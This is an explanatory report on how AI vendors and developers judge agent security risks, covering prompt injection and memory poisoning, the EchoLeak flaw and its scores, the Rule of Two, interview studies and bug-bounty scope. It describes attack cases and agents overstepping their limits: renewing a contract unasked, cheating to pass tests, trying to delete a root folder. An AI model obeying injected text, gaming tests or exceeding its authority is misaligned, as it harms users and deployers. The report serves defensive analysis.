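# How AI vendors judge and rank the security risks of AI agents

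## What security risks do AI agents bring, and who has to judge them?

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal by using an AI model to choose and carry out steps with tools such as email, a web browser or a command line. Unlike a chatbot, which drafts a reply for its user to send, an agent can send the reply itself. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of large AI developers, acknowledges that the term has no settled definition but defines it in much the same way. Agents in use today include office assistants, browsing agents that navigate websites, and coding agents that write and run software on a programmer's machine.

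Because AI agents act, an error or attack that would once have produced a bad answer can now leak a document, delete a file or spend money. The companies behind these agents have to decide which weaknesses to fix, which to accept and which to set aside until someone demonstrates them. Here, a vendor is a company that offers others an agent, or the model or framework it runs on. A developer is any person or team that builds an agent, and a deployer is an organisation that uses a vendor's agent and sets its permissions. One company can be all three.

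### An email assistant at work

Suppose a user asks an email assistant to deal with the morning's messages. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which gives design advice to developers, uses a hypothetical assistant of this kind, Email-Bot, as its running example. In rough outline, the harness, the ordinary software around the model, first assembles a text from the vendor's standing instructions, the user's request and a list of available tools. The model responds with a call to the mail tool to fetch the unread messages. The harness runs the call and adds the messages to the text. The model then processes the longer text and produces the next step, perhaps a search through older mail for context. Finally, the model produces a call to the sending tool, with a recipient and a body, and the harness sends the reply.

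When the harness fetches the user's mail, it may pass an attacker's text to the model. Anyone who knows the user's address can send an email that tells the model to collect private messages and forward them to a stranger. If the model does so, the harness sends the stolen messages from the user's own account. Text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions is called prompt injection. It is direct when the attacker types the text into the agent, and indirect when the agent reads it in other content, such as an email, a web page, a document or the output of another tool. An agent that keeps notes between sessions may also store the instruction and act on it later, which security researchers call memory poisoning.

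A model cannot simply ignore instructions that arrive by email. Willison (2025), the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", gives the usual explanation in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. The vendor's rules, the user's request and a stranger's email all reach the model as one sequence of tokens, the fragments of text it processes, and the model has no reliable way to rank instructions by where they came from. Its behaviour also varies from one run to the next, so a defence that holds in ten trials may fail in the eleventh.

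*Ring-0 by Default* (2026), which treats agents as a kind of operating system, calls a hijacked agent a "confused deputy", an older term for a program that holds a user's authority but lets somebody else direct it. The email assistant is authorized to read the inbox and send mail, so nothing it does looks unusual on the mail server. On this view, defending against the attack requires no new theory, only protections that operating systems acquired decades ago. This is persuasive about limiting the damage, since such protections can stop a hijacked agent from reaching a file or a server, but they do not stop the model from being fooled.

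Attempts to stop prompt injection have a poor record. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, summarises an October 2025 test in which fourteen researchers, some of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve published defences. Their attacks adapted over many tries and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the developers of most had reported attack success rates near zero. Human attackers in a competition with 500 participants got past all twelve. The test covered defences against jailbreaking (talking a model out of its own rules) as well as prompt injection, and it did not measure complete products with limits on their tools. Still, it shows that a vendor can conclude little from a defence's success against a fixed list of known attacks. In June 2026 Ariel Fogel, a researcher at Pillar Security, still described prompt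 injection as unsolved, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe*.

### Overreach without an attacker

An agent can also do harm without being attacked. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives the example of an agent that processes invoices and finds that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse. Its work depends on the service, so it tries to renew the subscription. Even if the supplier is approved and the price is within the agent's spending limit, nobody has authorised the agent to enter into a contract. An employee would have recognised the renewal as a new commitment and asked first, and conventional software would have stopped because no rule covered the case.

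An agent overreaches when it pursues its task by means that its user never granted. *Securing Agentic AI*, a discussion paper from Singapore of October 2025, attributes this either to the agent misunderstanding what the user wants or to imperfect training that left it with goals nobody intended. Its example of the second cause is a coding agent that cheats to pass a test when the user wanted working code. Overreach has also been reported in real use. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) collects problem reports about OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers. The reports include complaints of agents acting beyond their intended permissions, as well as weak passwords and flaws open to injection.

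Hijacking and overreach sometimes overlap. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) describes an "unintentional" prompt injection, in which a user's badly worded request accidentally overrides the system's instructions. The same safeguard may also help against both problems. If a person has to approve every new contract, it matters less whether the agent proposed one because of a forged email or a bad inference.

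The difference matters a lot, though, to the people who sort reports. A hijacking has an attacker, a victim and usually a series of steps that a researcher can write down and repeat. Overreach may involve only a user who is unhappy with the result, which a vendor can plausibly call a quality problem and send to another team. The Frontier Model Forum's paper concentrates on attacks and adds that the same measures may help against accidents.

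### Two rules of thumb

Since no vendor can promise that a model will ignore hostile text, much practical advice concerns what an agent can do once it has been tricked. Willison warns against a "lethal trifecta" of abilities: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. An agent with all three can retrieve private data and send it to an attacker. The email assistant has all three almost by definition, because it reads the user's inbox, receives messages from strangers, and sends mail.

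Meta's Rule of Two turns the warning into a limit. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- it processes untrustworthy inputs;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering something outside the conversation, for example by making a payment. Willison welcomed this addition because his own trifecta covers only the theft of data. Under Meta's rule, an agent that needs all three properties may run only with supervision, such as a person who approves its actions. Meta modelled the rule on a 2019 guideline from the Chromium web browser project. The guideline, which Willison (2025) quotes from *Chromium Docs*, limits programmers to combining at most two of three things: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

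The rule allows three designs for Email-Bot. The assistant can read mail only from trusted senders, it can work in a test environment with no real mailbox, or it can send mail only when the recipient is trusted or a person has checked the draft. The first design would miss messages from new customers, and the second is little use as an assistant. The third keeps most of the usefulness, which probably explains its appeal, but it depends on the user reading each draft before approving it. Meta lists users blindly confirming warnings among the ways a compliant design can fail, and admits that some sought-after uses, such as background tasks where a person cannot keep stepping in, will not fit the rule easily.

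According to Infosecurity Magazine, Fogel said both rules help limit damage but that research had already shown attacks working with only two of the properties present. An assistant that reads strangers' mail and the user's inbox but cannot send anything can still give the user a false summary, which may lead the user to pay a fraudulent bill. Meta says the rule does not address the agent's own mistakes or lesser consequences, such as misinformation in its responses. A vendor that follows the Rule of Two has therefore dealt with the worst outcomes of one kind of attack but still has to judge the other risks.

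### Who can act, and who can pass the risk on

Several parties can reduce the danger to the email assistant's user. The model's developer can train it to resist injected instructions. The assistant's vendor decides which tools are on by default and whether sending an email requires confirmation. A tool provider can limit what its mail connector returns and permits. The deployer, such as the user's employer, chooses which mailboxes the agent may open and keeps the logs. The user decides what to connect and what to approve. The Frontier Model Forum also lists the websites and merchants that agents deal with, which may be able to detect how far an agent's authority extends.

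No party on this list controls the whole chain, and *Securing Agentic AI* concludes that none can guarantee security alone. That is fair as a description of the engineering, but it also gives each party a defensible reason to leave a risk to the next one. The model's developer can say that the vendor gave the agent too many tools, the vendor can say that the employer granted too much access, the employer can say that the user approved the message, and all three may be right.

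In its guide, OpenAI holds the person or organisation that deployed an agent responsible for the outcome. When a provider runs the agent platform, it often takes on more of the responsibility for securing the service and keeping customers' data separate. The customer still has to decide who may start the agent, which data it can open, how much authority it has and when a person must approve its actions. OpenAI sells agents, so it has a stake in how these responsibilities are divided, and its guide is advice to customers rather than a legal ruling.

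Willison, who has no such stake, is harsher on one point. He wrote in 2025 that vendors had promptly fixed almost all of the data-theft flaws he had collected, but that they can do nothing to protect users who combine tools from different sources. He partly blamed the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting tools to models, because it encourages users to do this. However, users make these choices with the settings and warnings that a vendor has given them, so a vendor that passes a risk to users has still made a decision about that risk.

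### The ordinary tools for ranking flaws

Security teams' basic method for ranking flaws, which predates agents, is to multiply likelihood by impact. If a flaw has a 1% chance per year of causing a loss of $1 million, its expected cost is $10,000 a year, the same as that of a flaw with a 10% chance of a $100,000 loss. Both numbers are hard to estimate for agents. The likelihood can jump when somebody publishes a working attack, and the impact depends on permissions that the vendor may never see. An injection that achieves little in a closed test environment can empty a file store if the agent has broad access. OpenAI's guide therefore tells customers to look for an agent's "maximum completed effect", meaning the most consequential thing it can finish before another independent decision has to be made.

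The software industry has built shared institutions around this calculation. A CVE is a public identifier for one vulnerability. CVSS is a standard score from 0 to 10 for a vulnerability's severity. A vendor's published disclosure policy states how outsiders may report flaws and which kinds of flaw are "in scope", meaning the vendor accepts reports of them. A bug bounty is a disclosure programme that pays for accepted reports. Vendors differ in which agent flaws they accept.

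EchoLeak is an example of an agent flaw handled with these tools. Researchers at the security company Aim Security reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. It affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a company's mail and files. An outsider could make Copilot disclose internal data by sending one email, and the victim did not have to click on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May and published the identifier CVE-2025-32711 in June (Reddy and Gujral, 2025, *EchoLeak*). Microsoft reported no known attacks on customers.

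Two bodies scored the flaw differently. Microsoft gave it 9.3, which counts as critical; the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) gave it 7.5, which counts as high. The entry in the public database GCVE (2025) makes it possible to see why. Both agreed that the attack was easy, with an exploitability value of 3.9: it worked over the network and needed no special conditions, no account and no action by the victim. They parted over the impact. Microsoft judged that the damage spread beyond the component with the flaw, and that the attacker could alter some data as well as read it. NVD judged neither to be the case. Microsoft's impact value came to 4.7 and NVD's to 3.6. CVSS adds exploitability and impact, multiplies the sum by 1.08 if the damage spreads beyond the component, and rounds up:

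- Microsoft: (3.9 + 4.7) × 1.08 ≈ 9.3
- NVD: 3.9 + 3.6 = 7.5

So experts can put the same flaw in different classes, and in this case the vendor judged it more strictly.

Neither number measures how likely an attack is, but the entry has other fields for that. The US cybersecurity agency CISA put exploitation at "none" and technical impact at "total", and Microsoft rated the maturity of attack code as unproven. STAR Labs' *Microsoft 365 Copilot's Business Chat* (2025) reports a second Copilot flaw with the same profile. It lists Microsoft's severity rating as "critical", the attack code as unproven, and the status as "not exploited". The page also gives an EPSS score of 0.7%, which is an estimate of the probability that somebody will exploit the flaw within the next 30 days.

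A CVE works best for a clearly bounded flaw that a vendor can fix completely, but many agent risks are not bounded in this way. *ASTELD* (2026), a scheme for classifying agents, finds the whole lethal trifecta in the design of OpenClaw, whose model handles trusted instructions and untrusted content in the same security zone as tools with full control of the machine. The paper calls this an architectural property, "not a bug in the traditional sense". Microsoft could close the route that EchoLeak used, but that fix could not give the model a reliable way to tell instructions from data.

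### "Theoretical", "acceptable" and "serious"

The words "theoretical", "acceptable" and "serious" describe much of how vendors treat such risks. A theoretical risk is one the vendor treats as not shown to be exploitable, or not exploited, in real use. An acceptable risk is one the vendor recognises but chooses to leave in place or pass to the user or deployer. A serious risk is one the vendor treats as requiring a fix, a restriction, a delay or a public warning. Vendors do not usually sort their risks this way, but these categories help compare what different companies say and do.

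"Theoretical", "acceptable" and "serious" describe different aspects of a risk, not levels on a single scale. "Theoretical" refers to the evidence for a risk, or its likelihood, so a single demonstration can make the word obsolete even if the product hasn't changed. "Acceptable" refers to a decision, which depends on what a repair would cost, what the feature is worth and who would bear the loss. "Serious" mainly refers to impact.

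A vendor that calls a risk theoretical may mean that nobody has made the attack work, or only that nobody is known to have suffered from it. Reddy and Gujral write that prompt injection attacks were "largely considered theoretical" before EchoLeak, with no confirmed real-world breaches. Yet researchers had already demonstrated the attack many times. Willison lists working data-theft attacks on more than a dozen commercial products, going back to ChatGPT in April 2023. No victim was known before EchoLeak, and EchoLeak had no known victim either.

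A risk can be theoretical, acceptable and serious at once. A vendor might release the email assistant with a confirmation step before each message goes out. If the vendor knows of no customer who has lost mail to a hidden instruction, the risk is theoretical in the weaker sense. If it releases the product knowing that the model cannot reliably refuse such instructions, it has judged the risk acceptable. The risk is also serious because a successful attack would expose a private inbox, so the vendor restricts sending and warns its users. This example is hypothetical, but Meta's advice comes close to it. Meta calls prompt injection a "fundamental, unsolved weakness" of all language models and restricts what agents may do because of it, but still allows an agent with all three dangerous properties to run if a person supervises it.

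## How do people who build agents say they rank the risks?

A search in October 2026 found no survey in which vendors or developers sort the security risks of agents into theoretical, acceptable and serious ones. In a few studies, researchers asked developers which risks worry them and which they deal with first. The most detailed is *The Perils of Agency*, for which Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers from different product teams at IBM. The teams' agents did work such as answering customers' questions, maintaining computer systems and handling bank transactions.

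### How the interviews worked

In a questionnaire before the interview, each developer described their product and chose, from eight principles for human-centred AI, the three that concerned them most. One principle combined privacy and security; others included performance and testing, accountability, and fairness. The researchers had matched each principle with risks from the AI Risk Atlas, a published catalogue, and the developers rated how relevant those risks were to their products.

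The interview lasted about an hour. For each chosen principle, the developer first recalled a recent team discussion of a risk under it. The developer then ranked five risks by importance on an online whiteboard and explained the order. The researchers had picked the five at random from those the developer had rated as relevant, so the developer's greatest worry might not be among them.

The last exercise was a bow-tie analysis, which examines one risk at a time. The developer puts the risk in the middle of a diagram, with its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. The developer then adds preventive controls, which keep a cause from leading to the risk, and protective controls, which reduce the consequences if the risk occurs.

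For the email assistant, one risk might be that it sends confidential information to a stranger. An instruction hidden in an incoming message could cause this, and asking the user to approve every new recipient would be a preventive control. The assistant might also confuse two contacts with similar names, which a rule limiting it to addresses in the company directory would help prevent. On the other side of the diagram, one consequence might be that the stranger logs in with a leaked password. A protective control would be an alert that prompts the company to cancel the password at once. In the study, each developer drew such a diagram for one of the ranked risks that their team had already tried to reduce.

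### What the developers worried about

Lee and colleagues grouped the concerns from the interviews into ten risks.

| Risk | Developers who raised it (of 35) |
|---|---|
| Inaccurate model output | 19 |
| Actions that nobody can explain or trace | 16 |
| Leaks of confidential or personal information | 14 |
| Attacks on, or damage to, the agent's tools and data | 10 |
| Agent breaks the rules set for it | 8 |
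| Results that nobody can reproduce | 8 |
| Unclear accountability for the agent's actions | 8 |
| Errors that build up across components | 7 |
| Delays that build up across components | 4 |
| Unauthorised use of the agent | 3 |

These figures show how many people raised each theme, not how common or harmful each problem is. Only three developers raised unauthorised use, for example, but one of them had found in testing that an attacker could take complete control of the machine running the agent.

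Developers worry about inaccuracy largely because agents work in a series of steps, and an error at any step can make the whole task fail. If each step succeeds 95% of the time and the errors are independent, a ten-step task succeeds only about 60% of the time. One developer of an IT agent set a minimum performance of 80%, reasoning that anything lower would harm the system the agent was supposed to help.

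The table mixes attacks with accidents. The ten developers in its fourth row worried about new routes for attackers and about agents that misuse a tool or damage something on their own. A company cybersecurity team had flagged one IT agent for trying to find and delete the root folder, which holds everything else on a computer. The developer's description of the incident includes no attacker. The row therefore doesn't show how many developers fear a hijacked agent.

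The counts also depended on which questions each developer was asked. According to the paper's appendix, 24 developers chose performance and testing among their three principles, 20 chose transparency and explainability, 18 chose privacy and security, and only two chose fairness. The 17 who did not choose privacy and security were therefore asked no question aimed at it, although the researchers had put some kinds of attack under reliability and safety.

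Security is more prominent in the rankings than in the table. The appendix lists each developer's five risks, apparently from most to least important, since the order fits what several of them said in the interviews. Sixteen developers had a leak of confidential information, either to a user or to another tool, among their five risks, and 13 of them ranked a leak first. Eleven of the 16 had both kinds of leak on their list, so a random order would have put a leak first for about five developers (11 × 2/5 + 5 × 1/5 = 5.4). All 16 had already named privacy and security as a main concern, which makes the result less surprising, but it shows that developers who care about security do not automatically rank it below performance.

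Developers seem to care less about how a leak might happen. The closest risk to prompt injection on the study's list was "exploit trust mismatch", in which an attacker uses injection to get from a less trusted part of a system into a more trusted one. Six developers included it among their five risks, and none ranked it first. Six people are too few to prove much, but a developer can rank a data leak first because clients would be furious, without having thought hard about the email that might cause it.

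One of the main conclusions Lee and colleagues draw is that developers put product and business risks ahead of wider harms, such as lost jobs and the erosion of users' privacy. The prominence of leaks is consistent with this, because the leaks that developers described mostly concerned company files and customer data, which clients ask about. One developer ranked leaks to outside tools first for that reason. Developers hardly mentioned another privacy issue, which is how much an agent has to know about its user to work at all.

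### What moved a risk up or down

When explaining their rankings, 14 of the 35 developers cited the quality of the agent's work. They prioritized risks that would stop the agent from doing its job, make its results inconsistent, or make it slow and expensive. Thirteen considered whether users would adopt the product. One of them ranked redundant actions first because an agent that keeps repeating steps frustrates people until they stop using it. Twelve considered failures after release, such as a false answer to a question about a credit card, and 11 considered the legal or financial consequences of breaking regulations. Nine considered business objectives, including what clients were asking for.

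Security is not a separate reason on this list, but it can fall under several of the others. A stolen customer file, for example, is a failure after release, may break data protection law, and gives clients a reason to leave. The list suggests that a security risk ranks higher when somebody can connect it to the product's success, which is harder to do when the victims are neither users nor clients.

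Developers also considered how well prepared they were for a risk. Some ranked a risk higher because they did not know how to deal with it, a finding Lee and colleagues call counterintuitive. One put leaks of proprietary data first because an agent can leak information in many unpredictable ways and nobody fully understands the remedy. Developers ranked risks lower when the fix was simple. They also ranked risks lower when they trusted their existing system to handle them, with 14 of the 35 citing confidence in the model, the tools or the architecture and 13 citing existing data protection.

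This makes sense if developers rank the risk that remains after their defences are in place. Suppose a data leak and a wrong tool call would each cost $100,000, and each has a 10% chance of happening in a year without protection. Both then have an expected cost of $10,000 a year. If a well-tested check stops nine in ten wrong tool calls, their expected cost falls to $1,000. The expected cost of the leak stays at $10,000 because nobody has a good remedy for it, so the leak should rank first.

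The "nine in ten" is the weak point, because the ranking is only as accurate as the developer's estimate of the defence. One developer ranked invented tool calls low because the team used ReAct, a method in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting, and because larger models "don't hallucinate anymore". That confidence may be justified, since hallucinations don't adapt to a defence the way attackers did in the October 2025 test of published defences. A team that ranks prompt injection low because it trusts its filter may be badly mistaken.

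Some of these explanations resemble the theoretical and acceptable classes, although the developers did not use those labels. One developer trusted the existing system, which comes close to treating a risk as theoretical. Another ranked the exploitation of trust last because it was "much longer along the road map", which amounts to accepting the risk for now. A third said that "if it's transparent, people can take the risk", meaning that the product team accepts a risk on condition that the user knows about it.

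### What held mitigation back

Ranking a risk highly did not guarantee that a team would address it. The developer who ranked data leaks first said the team had few engineers and had put other functions ahead of work on risks. Of the 35 developers, 22 described the engineering work that mitigation requires. A guardrail adds parts to an already complicated system, and somebody has to maintain it as new attacks appear. Twelve developers said that controls made the agent perform worse, ten that mitigation competed with business priorities, and nine that they were short of time. Six mentioned the cost of running extra checks.

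Fifteen developers described risks they did not regard as theirs to deal with. One said that as "the tech guy" he or she could make results as reproducible as possible, but that the organisation was responsible for anything beyond that. Teams inside one company can also pass a risk along, just as separate companies do. One team's agent depended on a vulnerable tool that belonged to another team. That team had other priorities, so the agent's developers had to look for a workaround.

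The developers also disagreed about how much responsibility the user should bear. One regarded the agent as a tool and thought that office workers are to blame when their tools fail. Another thought that nobody should lose their job over an agent's mistake. Two IBM teams could therefore build the same confirmation button but disagree about how much responsibility a user accepts by clicking it.

Nine developers said that agents were too new for IBM to have established practices or clear responsibilities, and one complained that there were hardly any senior colleagues to ask. IBM had an AI ethics board and software for governing AI at the time, but Lee and colleagues did not assess how well these covered agents. The rules the developers needed may not have existed, or they may have existed but never reached the teams.

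### Making the agent less of an agent

Lee and colleagues see a central tension in that the abilities that make an agent useful also create its risks, and many controls reduce those abilities. Fifteen developers limited how far their agents could adapt, for instance by fixing some responses in advance. Eight restricted the agents' tools and surroundings, seven their autonomy, and five the difficulty of their goals.

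The team behind one IT agent gave up much of the flexibility it had wanted from an agent. Its developer had replaced a fixed-keyword search with an agent that wrote its own database queries from users' questions. The agent could handle more varied requests but did not behave the same way twice. Users had presumably gained something by the time of the interview, but the developer then described the product as a "predefined workflow".

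Similarly, another developer said that "the more you limit these tools, the less valued" the product becomes. This gives a vendor a commercial reason to leave a known risk in place even when a control exists, particularly if the vendor markets the agent as able to work independently.

Some controls restrict the agent less. Nine developers controlled which data and tools the agent could reach, and some of them gave it the same data permissions as its user. One team barred its sales agent only from using Google Search together with a database of confidential sales figures. That breaks up Willison's lethal trifecta but leaves both tools available for other work. A team can also let an agent act freely if the agent can undo the results, for example by restoring a deleted file from a backup. But developers pointed out that some actions cannot be undone. An agent cannot take back an email once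 a stranger has read it, for instance.

Fourteen developers added checks on the agent's work, often by having a second model review the output of the first. These checks don't restrict what the agent can do, but the reviewing model makes mistakes too. Seventeen of the 35 worried that their controls were inconsistent, and one said "you are introducing another point of failure". Ten said they lacked good ways to assess risks, for example because a client could not supply enough realistic test cases. Such a team can hardly tell whether a control has made the agent safer or just more limited. One developer had resorted to a disclaimer, which they called "a crappy solution".

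### How far the IBM results reach

All 35 developers worked for one company, and the researchers recruited only people who had already dealt with an agent's risks. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that such people may be more aware of risks than most. If so, the shortage of tested controls and clear ownership is probably at least as bad among developers who have never thought about these risks.

The three people who sorted the developers' statements into themes were IBM employees, and Hao-Ping Lee conducted the interviews while at IBM Research. To guard against bias, the team developed the themes with authors from outside the company. That helps with interpreting the transcripts, but it cannot reveal any criticism that a developer withheld because the interviewer was from the same company.

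The study also covers every kind of product risk, from slow responses to job losses. Its participants mostly build products and may have little contact with the staff who answer vulnerability reports or decide whether a release goes ahead. The interviews are therefore good evidence of which other concerns compete with security inside a product team, but much weaker evidence of IBM's policy as a vendor.

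### Developers outside IBM

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, found a similar order of priorities. It drew on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of 306 people who were building agents, conducted between April and November 2025. Its main results come from the 86 survey responses about agents in regular or pilot use. Asked for their top priority in development, 38% chose core technical performance, a broad category that covers reliability, robustness and scalability. Another 17% chose compliance, and 3% chose governance. In the interviews, teams put quality and correctness ahead of security.

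These teams told Pan and colleagues that much of their security came from how they had designed their systems. For example, one agent that investigated faults in live software could write a report for the engineers but could not change anything itself. Among the agents in the survey, 68% took at most ten steps before a person stepped in, and 52% served the organisation's own employees. A team can reasonably worry less about attackers when its agent is read-only and only colleagues can use it. Such an agent can still leak data, though, and 69% of the agents in the survey retrieved confidential information.

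If a company opens an internal agent to customers and lets it make changes, it loses the security that came from those limits, and Pan and colleagues warn that riskier uses still lack systematic protection. Companies may already be loosening the limits. In June 2026 the Frontier Model Forum wrote that the most capable agents could reliably carry out long sequences of actions on their own. The survey is at least a year old, and the researchers recruited participants largely through their professional networks and events for agent builders, so its percentages are a poor guide to the whole industry today.

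*Focused on the User, Overlooking the Risks* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 28 independent developers in China, who work alone or in small groups and so have fewer colleagues to catch what they miss. The researchers found most of them through the social networks Rednote and WeChat, and only one had a background in security or privacy. When asked about security and privacy risks, the developers tended to talk about harmful content and false answers, which users notice and complain about. They showed little awareness of attacks on the model or of what happens to data they pass to outside services.

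Zhang and colleagues call it a mistake to count harmful content and false answers as security risks. That is partly a matter of definition, since an agent that acts on a false answer can do as much damage as one under attack. The IBM developers also moved between the two kinds of risk. The gap in awareness is harder to dismiss. The independent developers relied on safeguards they had put together themselves, and they often told users about privacy through chat groups and pop-up messages instead of a formal policy. They put functionality before security and were short of time and money. They usually accepted the main responsibility for their products but passed part of it to the model and platform providers.

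The Chinese interviews suggest that some developers have never heard of certain attacks, so they have not judged them "theoretical", "acceptable" or "serious". From the outside, their products may look exactly like those of a team that weighed the risks and accepted them.

### When a government asked vendors

Other surveys about agent security had different respondents. The Ponemon Institute, for example, asked 1,878 IT and security practitioners how their companies use AI and deal with its risks. They answered mainly as buyers and users of AI. The software company OpenText paid for the survey, which is described in Security Management's *From Data Theft to Security Control Doubts*. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) draws on experts, who were trying to identify future research problems.

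The US government has come closest to asking vendors directly. In January 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the standards agency NIST, published the *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, which anyone could answer. NIST asked about three sources of security risk: hostile content that an agent reads, models that are themselves insecure (for instance because somebody tampered with their training data), and overreach, where an agent takes harmful actions without any attacker.

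Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) report in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* that respondents widely agreed that agents bring new security threats and that worries about these threats are holding back adoption. Respondents also agreed that the basic principles of cybersecurity still apply but need adapting. A vendor that shares these views would find it difficult to dismiss agent security as merely theoretical. But the findings combine many kinds of respondents, and people who answer a call about security probably already consider the subject important.

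Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, was one of the vendors that responded. It named prompt injection, memory poisoning and the supply chain of tools as areas of attack specific to agents, and described controls such as letting users approve a plan before the agent carries it out. Vendors can name threats more easily than they can disclose which ones they will fix first, and the terms of the call discouraged that disclosure. NIST told respondents that it would publish their answers without redaction and that they should leave out confidential business information, which would include a list of the weaknesses a vendor has decided to accept.

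## Which agent flaws do vendors' reporting rules accept as security problems?

Vendors rarely publish lists of the weaknesses they have decided to tolerate, but their disclosure policies reveal some of them. In these policies, written before any particular report arrives, vendors commit to examining certain kinds of flaw, and often to paying for some and refusing others. If the company behind the email assistant puts hidden instructions in scope, a researcher who finds a working attack can hold the company to its commitment to investigate. If the company excludes them, researchers have less reason to look for such attacks, and the company has stated publicly that it does not treat them as a security problem.

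A vendor's reporting rules apply only to what outsiders report. The vendor may still fix a flaw that its bounty program excludes, or pay for a report and then fail to fix the flaw.

### A study of 264 vendors

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined how 264 AI vendors handle reports of flaws. They took the companies from nine product lists by the market research firm Gartner, covering categories including AI models, code assistants and machine-learning platforms. They searched the bug bounty platforms HackerOne, Bugcrowd and Huntr, the web and each company's own site for a policy on such reports. They also looked for "security.txt" files, which websites use to tell researchers where to report flaws.

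Of 264 AI vendors, 168 had a documented channel for reporting security problems. The other 96, or 36%, had none, not even an email address for security matters. Bug bounties were the most common arrangement, at 40% of all vendors. Another 16% had a policy but offered no money, and 21 vendors (8%) gave only a contact address or similar channel.

The researchers used each document's headings to divide it into up to 15 standard elements, such as scope, ineligible flaws and how the vendor sets rewards. Only 48 of the 264 vendors (18%) explicitly mentioned AI flaws. The researchers took 422 passages from these vendors' policies and sorted them by theme. Two researchers independently coded the same 100 passages and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). One researcher then coded the rest. The team also compared archived versions of the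 48 policies, using a script to pick out altered passages, and found 205 changes concerning AI between 2018 and 2025.

Model providers were much more likely to address AI in their reporting rules than vendors that build on their models. Nearly half of the model providers did. Only 8% of them had no channel for reports, compared with 68% of data science and machine-learning platforms.

### What the policies accept

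Piao and colleagues counted how often the policies placed each type of AI flaw in or out of scope. The table gives some of their counts.

| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to data without permission | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Actions beyond the user's authorisation | 8 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
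| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

(The paper also gives 17% for hallucination, but one mention in seven is 14%.)

Each percentage is based on very few policies. The 71% for prompt injection comes from 14 mentions, and it would drop to 57% if two of the vendors that accept it stopped doing so. At least 250 of the 264 vendors did not name prompt injection in a public policy, so the figure does not mean that 71% of AI vendors accept reports of it.

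The overall pattern is more reliable than any single row. When vendors described a flaw by the security goal it violates, such as keeping one customer's data from another, they put it in scope in 29 of 32 mentions (91%). They were less consistent about flaws named after a technique for attacking the model, and least consistent about flaws in what the model writes. Model extraction is an exception among the techniques because vendors readily accept it. Piao and colleagues suggest they do so because the vendors' own intellectual property is at stake.

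The study covers AI products in general, which limits what it can show about agents. It puts all prompt injection in one category, so the count does not distinguish a user who tricks a chatbot from a stranger who hijacks someone else's email assistant. It has no category for overreach, where an agent exceeds its permissions without an attacker, although such cases might fall under authorisation.

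Vendors that accept AI flaws generally pay at least as much for them as for most ordinary flaws of similar severity. Of the 33 bounties with public rewards for AI flaws, 20 used the same scale as for other flaws. Nine paid more for AI flaws than for most ordinary flaws of similar severity, and four paid less. No vendor paid more for an AI flaw than for the most severe ordinary flaw.

### Proactive, silent and restrictive vendors

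Piao and colleagues sorted the 264 vendors into three profiles. One of these, "proactive", covers the 46 vendors that gave researchers some guidance about AI flaws. Nine of the 46, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, invited reports of AI flaws and explained what would count, often with examples or a separate severity scale. Another 29, including Amazon, Apple and Nvidia, added AI products or attacks to their ordinary lists of products and attacks, with little explanation. The remaining eight, including OpenAI and GitHub, generally did not regard AI problems as security vulnerabilities but offered another form or address for reporting them, without a reward.

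The 115 silent vendors had a channel for reports but did not mention AI, which did not always mean they rejected reports of AI flaws. For example, Cursor, which makes a coding agent, had patched a flaw that let attackers run code through prompt injection. Another 49 used a bounty platform that had added a field for AI flaws to its submission form, so a researcher could file a report there without knowing whether the vendor wanted it.

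"Restrictive" is a misleading name for the last 103 vendors, because 96 of them had no channel for reporting any kind of flaw. Only seven had a channel but ruled out AI reports. Tripadvisor declared attacks on its AI systems ineligible, and the bank Nubank described its exclusion as temporary. These seven and the 46 proactive vendors add up to 53, but the study counts only 48 vendors as mentioning AI, so the borders between the profiles are approximate. Still, few vendors refused AI reports outright. Most vendors without rules for AI had either a general policy or no policy.

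### Why vendors exclude a flaw

Eight vendors excluded AI flaws that had no demonstrable impact, which was the most common reason for exclusion. Seven excluded expected model behaviour, five results that a tester could not reproduce, four low-risk flaws, and two flaws that could not be patched.

These reasons fit the reading grid fairly well, although the vendors don't use its labels. A vendor that cites missing impact or poor reproducibility is treating the risk as theoretical, and a researcher can respond with a better demonstration. GitHub comes close to calling a risk acceptable when it describes some low risks as a "security/usability trade-off".

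"Expected behaviour" is harder to contest. Skyscanner, a travel search company, used the term for issues it considers acceptable from a language model. Showing that the behaviour occurs every time only confirms the vendor's description. To get the flaw accepted, a researcher has to persuade the vendor that the product should work differently, which is a decision about design and often about cost.

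### Do AI flaws need their own rules?

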